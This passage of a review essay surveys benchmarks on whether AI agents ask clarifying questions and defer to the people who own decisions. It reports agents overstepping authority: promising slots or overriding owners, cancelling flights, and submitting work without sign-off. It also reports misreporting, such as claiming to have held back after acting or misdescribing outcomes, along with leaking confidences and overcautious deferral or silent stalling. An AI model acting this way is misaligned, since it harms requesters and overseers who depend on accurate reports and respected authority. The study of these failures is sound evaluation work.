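| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
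| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This is generous because it assumes that any question would have obtained all the missing information.

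When the goal was missing, agents mostly failed to finish the task, and answers to their questions would have nearly tripled their success rate. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as usual but broke the constraint almost every time. They seldom asked about it, so answers would hardly have helped. They broke it so often partly because of the test's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it about. But offices have many such rules, such as the rule that only counsel may set the liability cap.

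The harness affected how often agents asked. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three, a wider spread than between models. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The two GPT models came first and second on complete tasks but fourth and fifth of five on incomplete ones.

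Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models incomplete office tasks and a way to ask for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. This is almost the reverse of the order on HiL-Bench's database tasks, where Gemini asked the most and the GPT models the least. The model versions, tasks and software all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a company can't predict how often an agent will ask from who made its model, so it has to test the model in the software it intends to use.

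### Stopping on some tasks and acting on others

All of HiL-Bench's tasks are incomplete, so an agent never has to recognise that it already has everything it needs. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a conflict between two records or a broken tool. An agent scores only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the other, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

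The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59% of their partners. A model that had completed a sound task was no more likely, and perhaps slightly less likely, to stop on its partner.

Models found it hardest to act when two pieces of evidence disagreed. They got 28% of pairs right on average in those cases, compared with 67% when they lacked a suitable tool. It made little difference whether the problem was visible at the start or came up during the work. In 74% of the failures on problems that came up later, the agent had already seen the evidence and carried on. Claude's failures on HiL-Bench looked similar, and in both tests, showing the agent more information would not have been enough.

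The models also were no more careful when more was at stake, although in decision theory a larger possible loss is a reason to ask sooner. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the unsound tasks that called for changing something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that called only for a report.

When the agents should have held back, they did so and explained why in 60% of runs. In 18% they stopped without raising the problem, which does no damage but leaves the requester unaware that someone needs to make a decision. In 20% they went ahead, and in 3% they took the action and then reported that they had held back. Several models cancelled a passenger's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

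Liu and colleagues count both refusing and asking a question as successes. Their scores therefore measure restraint, and an agent could score well without ever writing a question that someone could answer.

### Removing legal facts one at a time

Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to study the same balance in decisions about unemployment benefits. In one case, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Eligibility depends partly on whether the worker objected to the cut, so an official has to find that out before deciding. The researchers wrote 250 questions. Just over half lacked one to four critical facts, and the correct response to those was "inconclusive".

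Four AI systems received the relevant law and official guidance with each question. With an ordinary prompt, they answered 84–90% of the complete cases correctly but on average recognised only 15% of the incomplete ones. A single missing fact was much harder to spot than several. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases with four facts missing, compared with 30% of all incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact disqualifying the worker.

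A prompt telling the models to defer when critical information was missing helped, but it made some of them too cautious. GPT-5.2 recognised 90% of incomplete cases, up from 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. An agency that used this prompt would send its staff to investigate many cases that were ready to decide.

A checklist avoided most of this trade-off. In the researchers' method, SPEC, one copy of the model lists every fact that the law and guidance require. A second copy marks each item as settled or not, and quotes the passage that settles it. A third reviews the marks and judges whether any open item could change the outcome. The system decides only if no such item remains, and otherwise reports which facts it needs. With SPEC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 89% of both complete and incomplete cases right, though it had recognised 8% of incomplete cases without the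 method. When the researchers merged the independent review into the second step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

The same model found most of the gaps once it had to check a list, so much of its failure under the ordinary prompt came from not looking for them. The method needs guidance that spells out which facts matter, as Vera Zúñiga's medical scores do. A contract template provides part of such a list, but a request for "a short report on our suppliers" provides almost none of it.

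### When the answer arrives

A good question may not help if the agent asks it too late. To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took the decision to ask away from the agent. They removed information from 84 versions of tasks and supplied it in a message partway through the work, timed relative to the number of steps a fully informed agent needs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. An "input" is, for example, the data source the agent should use.

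| Task and missing item | No answer | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool tasks, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Software repairs, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Software repairs, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the short tool tasks, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as knowing the goal from the start, but an answer at the halfway point helped very little. When an agent misunderstands the goal, the mistake affects every later step. A missing input affects only the steps that use it, so the benefit of an answer about an input fell more gradually the later it came.

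The full results don't support, as a general rule, the abstract's stronger claim that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. On software repairs, agents that received late answers about goals and inputs still did much better than agents that received no answer. On the short tasks, the late results that fell below the baseline come from 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, too few to separate a small harm from chance. The third set of tasks, which took place in a simulated company, was so difficult that even fully informed agents rarely succeeded, and timing made little visible difference.

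When the models could choose for themselves, they asked late. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the task on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came at 50%. That may be early enough to ask which file to use, but on the short tasks it was too late to ask what the requester wanted. HiL-Bench's results show that an agent can't always ask earlier, because it discovers some gaps only partway through. It can still confirm the goal before it starts and ask about details as they come up.

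### Questions that miss the gap

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user decide what to leave out of a request, which researchers had decided in the tests so far. In *PersonaCUABench*, they gave a language model a standard web task, such as hiring a freelancer or ordering food, and the profile of a person, such as a retired person on a modest income. The model wrote the request as that person might, often leaving out requirements, and then answered up to five questions from the agent doing the task. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the simulated users' versions.

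In more than 2,600 runs with these users, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% of those questions, fewer than 150, targeted a requirement that the user had left out. A question can also be useful for another reason, such as getting approval for a payment, so the 24% is not quite a measure of question precision.

Asking more questions would not have recovered most of the loss. Among the runs that scored lower than runs of the same task with the original instructions, 60% failed on a requirement that the user had stated and the agent had tried to meet. Some of these failures were probably misreadings that a question could have cleared up. Only 17% of the lower-scoring runs lost points purely on requirements that the user never mentioned. HiL-Bench gives a different impression because its designers selected tasks in which the planted gaps were the main obstacle. It measures how well agents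 ask when success depends on asking, but it can't show what share of failures in ordinary use comes from missing information.

Forcing the agent to ask did not help either. An instruction to ask is of little use to an agent that doesn't know what information it is missing. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, it met 42.1% of the requirements for the users' requests, down from 43.4%. Afane and colleagues cite a similar result from MediQ, a test that simulates medical consultations, in which prompting models to ask questions lowered their performance by 11% compared with diagnosing immediately.

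The simulated user caused part of the problem. On tasks that involved taking an action, the forced question lowered GPT-6 Astra's score with the original instructions from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that were not in the task. It also contradicted its own profile in 11% of runs, though excluding those runs did not change the overall loss. Its satisfaction ratings exactly matched those of two human annotators only 37% of the time. Another 11% of the lower-scoring runs were not real failures, because the user had asked to see a draft first and the automatic checker penalised the agent for waiting.

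### The case for flagged assumptions

An agent can finish a draft without making the requester wait if it flags its assumptions. The results of *PersonaCUABench* further support this approach, because a draft can show that the agent misread something the requester did say, which it would have had no reason to ask about.

In AgentHabit, Song and colleagues gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks and recorded how each one responded to the first missing fact that could change the result. A model might ask and wait, ask while carrying on, state an assumption, treat a guess as established, or leave out the part that depended on the fact. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, whereas Qwen and Google's models often filled the gap without mentioning it. When requirements conflicted, GPT and Claude models usually explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while the others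 more often changed a requirement without saying so.

These habits are hard to change with a prompt. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to adopt their rarest response to missing information. The larger model's use of that response rose from 1.6% to 11.6% of runs, while the smaller model's stayed at 1.6%. By comparison, an instruction to decorate answers with symbols worked almost every time.

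HiL-Bench can't show whether stating an assumption is good enough. Its annotators removed every gap that had a sensible default, and stating an assumption works best for those gaps. A guess about any remaining gap is almost certain to be wrong, and the benchmark scores it the same whether or not the agent admits to guessing.

The other tests suggest where the approach fails. A flag doesn't help a passenger whose flight the agent has already cancelled, or an applicant whom it denies benefits while noting that a fact is unconfirmed. Correcting a finished draft also means that the answer comes very late. Very late answers did little for misunderstood goals on the short tool tasks but helped considerably with software repairs. An agent also can't flag a constraint it has never considered. And a flag protects the work only if the rest of the agent's report is accurate. In the lower-scoring runs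 of *PersonaCUABench*, the agent's final message misdescribed the outcome in 45% of the tasks that involved finding information and 26% of those that involved taking an action.

The case for flagging assumptions depends on how often requesters read them, notice the wrong ones and correct them, which none of these studies measured. The evidence so far favours flagging assumptions about details that are easy to change, and asking first about the goal, permission and anything the agent can't undo.

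### What a single all-knowing respondent leaves out

If the packaging contract were a HiL-Bench task, the payment term, the delivery date and the liability cap would all be in one list. The agent would send every question to the same tool and get the answer, regardless of whether the question was one for the finance lead, the purchasing manager or counsel. An agent that didn't know who decides what would score as well as one that did.

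Asking the respondent is also easier than asking a colleague in an office. It replies immediately, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to work on while it waits or when to send a reminder. It already has a list of the gaps, so a one-line question is enough, whereas counsel would need the background that a ticket supplies. If the agent asks the wrong question, it finds out at once, while a colleague might instead give a plausible answer, as the sales representative would with last year's figure.

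HiL-Bench also requires every gap to have one correct answer, written down in advance. That makes scoring reliable, but it turns every decision, such as next year's liability cap, into a fact someone already knows. In an office, counsel asked about the cap might reply with a question or change the clause.

Tests with one respondent still measure whether an agent notices gaps, which it must do before it can send them to anyone. Routing accuracy is the share of correctly raised gaps that go to the right person. If an agent raised 61% of the gaps, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks, and sent 80% of those to the right person, only 49% of all the gaps would reach someone who could settle them.

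## Tests in which knowledge and authority are spread across people

When an agent in an office lacks information, it has to work out whom to ask, and the first person it tries may not know the answer. To test this, researchers divide what the agent needs among several simulated people. In the simplest designs, these people only hold information. In others, they also control tools or have the right to make certain decisions, so an agent may know the right answer but lack the authority to act on it.

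### Finding the people who have the facts

*LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduced PeopleJoin, an early test of this kind that turns ordinary databases into fictional organisations of 2 to 20 people. Each person holds one document made from a database table. One of them asks the agent a question, and the agent can read only that person's document. To get the rest of the information, it has to search a staff directory, message colleagues and combine their replies. A language model plays each colleague, and the average question requires help from one or two of them.

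The directory is deliberately vague. An entry may list Chen as someone who might know about student demographics without specifying which facts Chen has. In 25% of the 500 test questions, two people each hold half of a table, so an agent that stops after one reply gets an incomplete answer. In 22%, the directory points to someone who doesn't have the information but knows who does. In 9%, nobody in the organisation has it, and the agent should say so.

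The packaging contract could easily produce the same problems. If the staff directory lists the sales representative under "supplier contracts", the agent may write to them about the liability cap, and the most useful reply would be that counsel should answer the question.

GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three models tested, scored 54.8 out of 100 for its answers. It contacted most of the people it needed to, but also a fair number it didn't. These models are several generations old, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The test's design is still useful because it includes redirection and unanswerable questions, both of which some newer tests leave out.

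No one in PeopleJoin makes decisions, though. A colleague who holds the right table is always entitled to answer from it, so the test has no cases where one person knows the answer and another has the authority to give it.

### Getting a colleague to act

Hsu and Lu added authority to their test, Incognita, and varied how the agent could reach it. They ran 18 customer-service tasks for a retailer under each of three conditions. In all three, a simulated customer reveals a detail only if the agent asks for it, and success depends mainly on whether the retailer's database ends up in the correct state.

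In the first condition, the agent has all 15 tools and can look up and change records itself. In the second, it has no tools and must send its requests to one participant, Vega, whose role description says it can do everything. In the third, six participants with names such as Aster and Boreal share the tools. None of them announces what it can do, so the agent has to ask to find out who does what. None sees the conversation with the customer, and each deals only with requests within its own role.

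Average success across four GPT models was 0.83 with direct access, 0.74 with one intermediary and 0.45 with six participants. The older models accounted for most of the drop from 0.74 to 0.45.

| Model | Success lost between one intermediary and six participants | Share of the required participants who did what the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.11 | 68% |
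| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.11 | 75% |

With only 18 tasks, the losses for the two newer models are too small to distinguish from chance. But the comparison suggests that a test with a single respondent can miss large differences between models. The four models scored too close together to rank with one intermediary, but with six participants, five of the six possible pairs of models could be distinguished by their scores. Hsu and Lu noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

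Agents had more trouble getting what they needed from participants than finding the right ones. Every model contacted at least 62% of the participants it needed, but GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to act. In 72 of the 118 failed runs with six participants, the agent approached the participant who held a missing fact but ended the task without it. In another 12, it never approached that participant. In 94 of the 118 failures, the run ended before the agent tried to make any change. With direct access, 23 of the 36 failures came from changes that the agent tried to make and got wrong.

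There are two possible reasons why contact so often failed to help. The agent may have asked badly, for example by leaving out something needed by a participant who couldn't see the customer's messages. Or the language model playing the participant may have refused a good request or answered it wrongly. Hsu and Lu's records don't show which explanation is right. If it is the first, better tickets would have helped the agents more than a better directory.

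The search also made tasks longer. With six participants, an agent took 26 actions per task on average, about twice as many as in the other conditions. Depending on the model, agents sent five to seven questions per task to participants who couldn't answer them, which in an office would interrupt colleagues needlessly.

Real colleagues would probably make the search shorter. Participants in Incognita never refer the agent to anyone else, whereas a real sales representative can reply "ask counsel". Moving from one intermediary to six participants also changes six things at once: there are more participants to choose from, nobody declares who can do what, participants have specialised roles, they turn down requests outside those roles, they make no referrals, and more language models take part. Any of these could have caused much of the drop. Hsu and Lu propose a version that tells the agent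 who can do what, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the right person.

### Knowing what belongs to someone else

Unlike the agents in Incognita, an agent with an email account can promise a customer almost anything without help. It will hold back only if it judges that it lacks the authority to make the promise.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests that judgement in 100 simulated workdays across 60 occupations, with 482 colleagues played by language models. These colleagues have their own goals and authority, and some press the agent to do things it shouldn't. Work arrives by email, chat and calendar. The clock moves forward 30 seconds each time the agent takes a turn, and the agent can also choose to wait. Afterwards, another language model grades the run on a list of checks, 566 in all. Each check is something the agent had to do or avoid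 doing, and it cites the file, message or person from which the agent could have learned this.

Under each agent's instructions, the owner of a piece of work is the person it belongs to, and that person decides its open questions. Ownership is "a fact about the work, not a rank", so a senior colleague may make a request without having the right to assign the work. A handbook in the agent's files lists who holds which authority. The agent has to look up owners there and respect what it finds, but it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

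On average, eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent could pass alone with what it was given, and 69.7% of the organisational checks, where the right action depended on other people. Among the organisational checks, they passed 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private. The strongest agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, completed 84% of the workdays without a failed check in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three.

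Barres and colleagues kept only workdays that at least one of four models had failed during development, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary offices. The gap between technical and organisational checks is more informative, since it appeared for every model at every level of effort.

### An offer the agent had no right to make

In one workday, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast pushes a local football show out of its nine o'clock slot. That afternoon, an advertiser writes to ask whether the show is still on, because a supporters' club is gathering to watch it. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, requires any replacement airing to go through the station's general sales manager. The agent should tell the advertiser that the nine o'clock airing is off and that the sales manager will be in touch about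 a new one.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 checks in one of its three attempts. In the other two, it did most of the job well but offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those attempts, the advertiser replied as if the slot were available, and the agent later had to write that no date was confirmed.

The agent also fails the check if it offers the slot but says that sales still has to confirm it. The advertiser can't approve the slot, and may tell the supporters' club about it before anyone at the station notices.

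Other models made the same mistake when they judged the agent's work. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of 446 workdays, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five approved more than half of the failed workdays. For the two attempts with the unapproved offer, the models approved the agent's conduct in all 30 readings and explicitly endorsed the offer in 19. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the programming director had authority to schedule the slot, which is true, but the contract gives someone else authority over the agreement with the advertiser. A company that wants a model to check its agents' conduct will therefore have to tell it who has authority over each decision.

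### Failures to ask, wait and defer

Barres and colleagues had a language model read every failed run and label what the agent had done. The labels below concern whom the agent should have asked or deferred to. The counts cover nearly 6,000 runs.

| Failure | What the agent did | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ask the person who knew | Relied on summaries, logs or assumptions instead of asking the colleague who had the answer | 274 |
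| Acted before a reply | Asked the right person, then went ahead within minutes | 154 |
| Overrode the person who decides | Narrowed, reversed, settled or blocked a decision that belonged to someone else | 309 |
| Promised what someone else had to approve | Committed a date, a slot or a colleague's time before the owner had agreed | 243 |
| Answered for the owner | Replied to a customer or executive on a matter that belonged to a colleague | 184 |
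| Gave in to the wrong person | Knew the rule or the owner but let someone without authority have their way | 271 |

Together these make up nearly a quarter of the failures that the model attributed to the agent. Failing to ask the person who knew accounts for 274 of the 1,435 cases in the table. In most of the others, the agent made a decision that belonged to someone else or let the wrong person make it, so asking is only part of what an agent has to learn. The counts don't show how often an agent fails in each situation, because some situations came up more than others.

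If an agent asks the right person a question but acts before getting a reply, a measure of routing accuracy would still count that as a success, even though the answer could not affect what the agent did. In 573 failed checks, agents made the opposite mistake and waited passively until a known deadline had passed.

Barres and colleagues ran nine models at a lower and a higher reasoning effort. The higher effort cut failures on things the agent had to do by 30%, and failures on things it had to refrain from by 10%. When they compared the two kinds of check within the same workdays, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the labelled failures, unfinished work fell by 38%, but there was no clear change in how often agents overstepped their authority. Longer reasoning seems to help agents remember more of their duties without making them much better at leaving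 other people's decisions alone.

Newer models overstep less. The three weakest configurations (a model at a given effort level) overstepped 2.4 times as often as the three strongest. The weakest three also left work unfinished 5.4 times as often, so overstepping makes up a growing share of the failures that remain.

Every question also reveals information to its recipient, so sending it to the wrong person can cause harm beyond wasting their time. In 315 failed checks, the agent gave private details to someone who should not have had them. In 333, it declined to reveal a secret but hinted at it in the refusal. Across 15 models, general capability correlated strongly with the pass rate on other checks (0.87) but had no clear relationship with keeping confidences (0.30). The ticket for the liability cap includes the contract's value and possible figures for the cap. Counsel needs these, but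 sending them to the supplier would weaken the company's position.

### Handing work to other agents

Companies are also starting to give AI agents different roles, so the agents have to pass work and questions to each other. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's systems. The instructions for each of the 300 tasks describe a business goal without saying who should do what, so the first agent has to work out which colleague to involve.

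The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. Strong models often did more than 80% of the individual roles' work correctly. Part of this difference arises because a whole task fails if one role fails. But Yu and colleagues also found that agents repeatedly left out necessary handovers, passed on too little context, or handed tasks over before the earlier work was ready. Some agents were asked to handle an article or file that the sender had not included.

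The agent that maintained the company's knowledge base had the lowest success rate of the operational roles. It did considerably better on tasks it started itself than on tasks that reached it at the end of a chain, which suggests that much of the problem was in what it received. Counsel would have the same problem if a ticket asked for "the cap" without naming the contract.

In 100 of the tasks, specialists in finance, legal and procurement had to approve or reject a request. The researchers deleted a required detail from some requests, and the specialist had to flag that it was missing. This is closer to an owner's work than to that of a requester's assistant. An owner's agent that notices such omissions could send an incomplete ticket back before a person spends time on it. The best model decided 80% of single approvals correctly. When approvals came in several stages, no model got more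 than 40% of the tasks entirely right.

### When the owner cannot give an answer

Even a well-written ticket can reach an owner who lacks what they need to decide. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) tested teams of four or five agents on 250 software repairs, with each agent acting for a different person. Only one agent could edit the code, another had to approve the specific files that changed, and a third was the only one that could submit the result. In most scenarios with a fifth agent, that agent had to sign off on quality, security or release readiness first.

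In the runs with the newest models, some of the agents responsible for this extra sign-off could not read their own records, so they had no basis for approving anything. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents waited for the sign-off until they ran out of turns. Teams of GPT-6.1 Sol or DeepSeek-V3.2 agents usually submitted the repair without it. Waiting respects the owner's authority but leaves the requester with nothing, while submitting without approval makes the requirement pointless. A ticket avoids both problems if it lists in advance whom the agent will tell when the owner can't decide.

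Approval was also weak evidence that the work was right. Among runs where a team of the newest models completed every required step, between 63% and 81% produced a repair that failed the software's official tests. The work had gone through the right agents, but none of them had caught the error. An owner's answer establishes who made the decision, but when the question is factual, the agent should still check the answer against whatever evidence it has.

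### Keeping a wrong answer out of the shared notes

An agent that asks several people for information has to combine their replies, some of which may be wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents in which each agent held part of the information about a patient or a disaster. One agent in each group received plausible but false evidence, and the group's shared notes also contained false facts. The researchers measured whether the group answered its current question, whether it identified the unreliable agent, and whether its notes were accurate at the end.

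Averaged over seven models and three settings, groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time. Their notes scored 43.1% for keeping the true facts and removing the false ones. Many correct answers didn't depend on the false facts. In one example, a group correctly answers a question about the north side of a disaster area while its notes still contain a false claim about the east side. The error causes problems when a later task uses it. When the researchers generated broader treatment plans from notes that contained errors, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on accurate notes.

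Facts got lost between agents even without false evidence. In two of the settings, the researchers also divided entirely reliable information among the agents. The notes were then about 34% less accurate than those of a system with all the information, while accuracy on the current question fell by only 7% and 12%.

Wan and colleagues reduced both problems by making the group resolve conflicts between agents, then check each fact in the notes against the sources it trusted, before answering. On average, this improved the notes by 83% and the answers by 18%, relative to the original scores.

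The contract could go wrong in the same slow way. If the agent writes "liability cap: £250,000" in its project notes after talking to the sales representative, this year's contract may still be correct, because counsel will supply the real figure. Next year, another agent may find the note and treat the figure as policy. The notes, like the ticket, should therefore label the figure as an unconfirmed recollection.

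### Naming one responsible agent

Each of the problems so far has an owner, even if the agent fails to find or respect them. Other problems fall between people's responsibilities and may go unmentioned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine running on the same model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. The goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose a balance. In the team version, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned each to a different coding agent.

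The teams mostly built less safe programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, it was about 35 points lower, and with two less capable models the difference was small. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents building only one part were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's.

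The researchers tried many remedies. A group chat partially helped some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either, nor did requiring agents to report concerns to the project manager. The reporting rule may have done so little because agents can only report concerns they have noticed.

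Naming one coding agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. This was effective with three of the five models but uneven with the other two. Teams reliably returned to the level of a single agent only when they had both a lead and a written safety specification, which the project manager shared with everyone before work began.

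All five models were Claude models, and the lead was an agent working on the task, not an outside person who received questions about it. The result is still relevant to addressing tickets, because making everyone responsible resembles posting a question in a team channel, while naming a lead resembles putting one person's name in the owner field. The lead also had the power to fix what it found, so naming an owner is unlikely to help much if that person has no authority to decide.

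### Findings that should apply to human owners

Some findings in these studies depend less than others on the simulated colleagues. When an agent promises a slot before writing to the sales manager, or makes a handover without the necessary file, the mistake is complete before any colleague can respond, so these failures should also appear with human owners. Barres and colleagues offer some support for this. They replaced the model playing the simulated colleagues with two others, and the agents' success rates did not change significantly.

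Fifty-four professionals also did some of the workdays themselves, and rated them 3.8 out of 5 for realism. They explained 286 checks they had missed, and in 204 of those cases said they would, or probably would, have met the check in their own jobs. They found the colleagues terser than real ones and the rules about hierarchy stricter than at their own workplaces. Some real sales managers would not mind the early offer to the advertiser, so the test may overstate how often overstepping causes trouble.

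The professionals found the work hard too. They passed 49% of the checks on authority and ownership, while the average agent passed 68%. The comparison isn't fair, because the professionals were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. But it suggests that part of the difficulty is learning who decides what, which anyone new to an organisation has to do, and that a company can reduce it for agents as it does for new staff, by writing this information down.

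Agents that act before getting a reply are likely to be a bigger problem with real people than with simulated colleagues. The simulated colleagues in CoworkerBench typically noticed a message after 12 minutes, and agents still acted without waiting for a reply. A human owner may take a day, which gives an agent far more time to act alone.

The difficulty of finding the right person is the hardest result to generalize to real workplaces. Incognita probably exaggerates it, because real people refer questions onward and companies publish lists of who does what. But simulated participants don't tire of misdirected questions, while a real person who receives several in a morning may start ignoring them. In none of these studies did an agent put its questions to a real person who owned the decision.

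The benefit of a named lead is more likely to apply to people than most findings about AI teams, because Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on people. Their sources include experiments on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and a study of the decisions behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster. But a human owner can be on holiday, or leave the company while the directory still lists their name, so a company that puts one name on each ticket also needs a deputy with the authority to decide.

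## How to score whether the flagged gaps are complete and well targeted

The simplest way to score an agent is to check only whether its finished work is right, but this is an unreliable measure of its questions because an agent can guess correctly, or ask a good question and still fail.

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *EGOUSEBENCH*, gave agents first-person video, as if from a user's smart glasses, and asked them to carry out the user's requests on simulated shopping, video and map websites. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view, and if the agent asked any question, the reply made clear which one the user meant. The score depended only on the final state of the website. Four of the models succeeded in a combined 78 of 112 runs on these tasks.

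Chen and colleagues then read the records of those 78 successes. In 69 of them, the agent made its selection while at least two things still fitted the request and called for different choices. The agent had asked and received an answer first in only three of the 78. A success rate of 70% is therefore very weak evidence of whether these agents could tell that a request was ambiguous.

Careful design makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks for an agent that operates a simulated phone, and each request leaves out details. The agent can infer some from a log of the owner's past activity, and can learn the others only by asking. Where possible, the ask-only details have values that differ from the app's defaults. Kimi K3 still got 39% of the ask-only details right on average, although it asked about only 16% of them.

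*PersonaCUABench* has examples of the opposite problem. In one task, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agent passed when it received the original request and asked nothing. Across the whole test, Li and colleagues found that when an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out, it then met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases when the task was to take an action, but in only 10 of 33 when the task was to find information.

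To score the questions themselves, a test needs an answer key that lists the gaps the agent should raise and, if the agent has to choose among people, who owns each gap.

### Gap recall, question precision and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 combines gap recall (the share of gaps in the key that the agent raised) with question precision (the share of its questions that address one of those gaps):

Ask-F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

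An agent could get high recall by asking about everything, or high precision by asking a single safe question. Ask-F1 combines the two measures as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five gaps and asks 50 questions, four of which address a gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%.

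If each question addresses at most one gap and the agent doesn't repeat itself, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2h ÷ (2h + n + m)

where h is the number of gaps the agent raised, n the number of needless questions and m the number of gaps it missed. In the example, that is 8 ÷ (8 + 46 + 1). A needless question and a missed gap lower the score by the same amount.

The combined score can hide large differences, so a test should also report the two fractions behind it. On HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 has an Ask-F1 of 42% and Kimi K2.6 has 40%. But Claude raised 50% of the gaps with a precision of 36%, while Kimi raised 29% with a precision of 62%. A company would have to deal with more needless questions from Claude and look for more silent guesses from Kimi.

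### Adding the right person to the score

PeopleJoin, the test that spreads documents across a fictional organisation, separately measures whether the agent contacts the right people, which none of the measures above does. Jhamtani and colleagues know which documents each answer requires, so they can work out the best set of people to contact. Precision is the share of the people contacted who belong to that set, and recall is the share of the set that the agent contacted. On questions about tables, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.89.

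The packaging contract shows how the measures differ. Suppose the agent sends four tickets and never asks about the delivery date.

| Ticket | Sent to | Does it need a person's answer? | Is this the right person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment term | Finance lead | Yes | Yes |
| Liability cap | Sales representative | Yes | No, counsel decides |
| Letterhead colour | Purchasing manager | No, either colour is acceptable | – |
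| Registered address | Purchasing manager | No, it is in a public register | – |

The key contains three gaps: the payment term, the liability cap and the delivery date. The address is material too, but the agent can look it up, so it doesn't need to ask about it.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap recall | 2 of 3 gaps | 67% |
| Question precision | 2 of 4 tickets | 50% |
| Ask-F1 | 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 1) | 57% |
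| Routing accuracy | 1 of 2 correctly raised gaps | 50% |
| Joint recall | 1 of 3 gaps | 33% |
| Joint precision | 1 of 4 tickets | 25% |
| Joint F1 | 2 ÷ (2 + 3 + 2) | 29% |

The three illustrative joint measures count a ticket only if it raises a gap listed in the key and goes to that gap's owner. The ticket about the liability cap went to the sales representative instead of counsel, so it counts against the agent twice, as a needless question to the sales representative and as a gap not raised with counsel.

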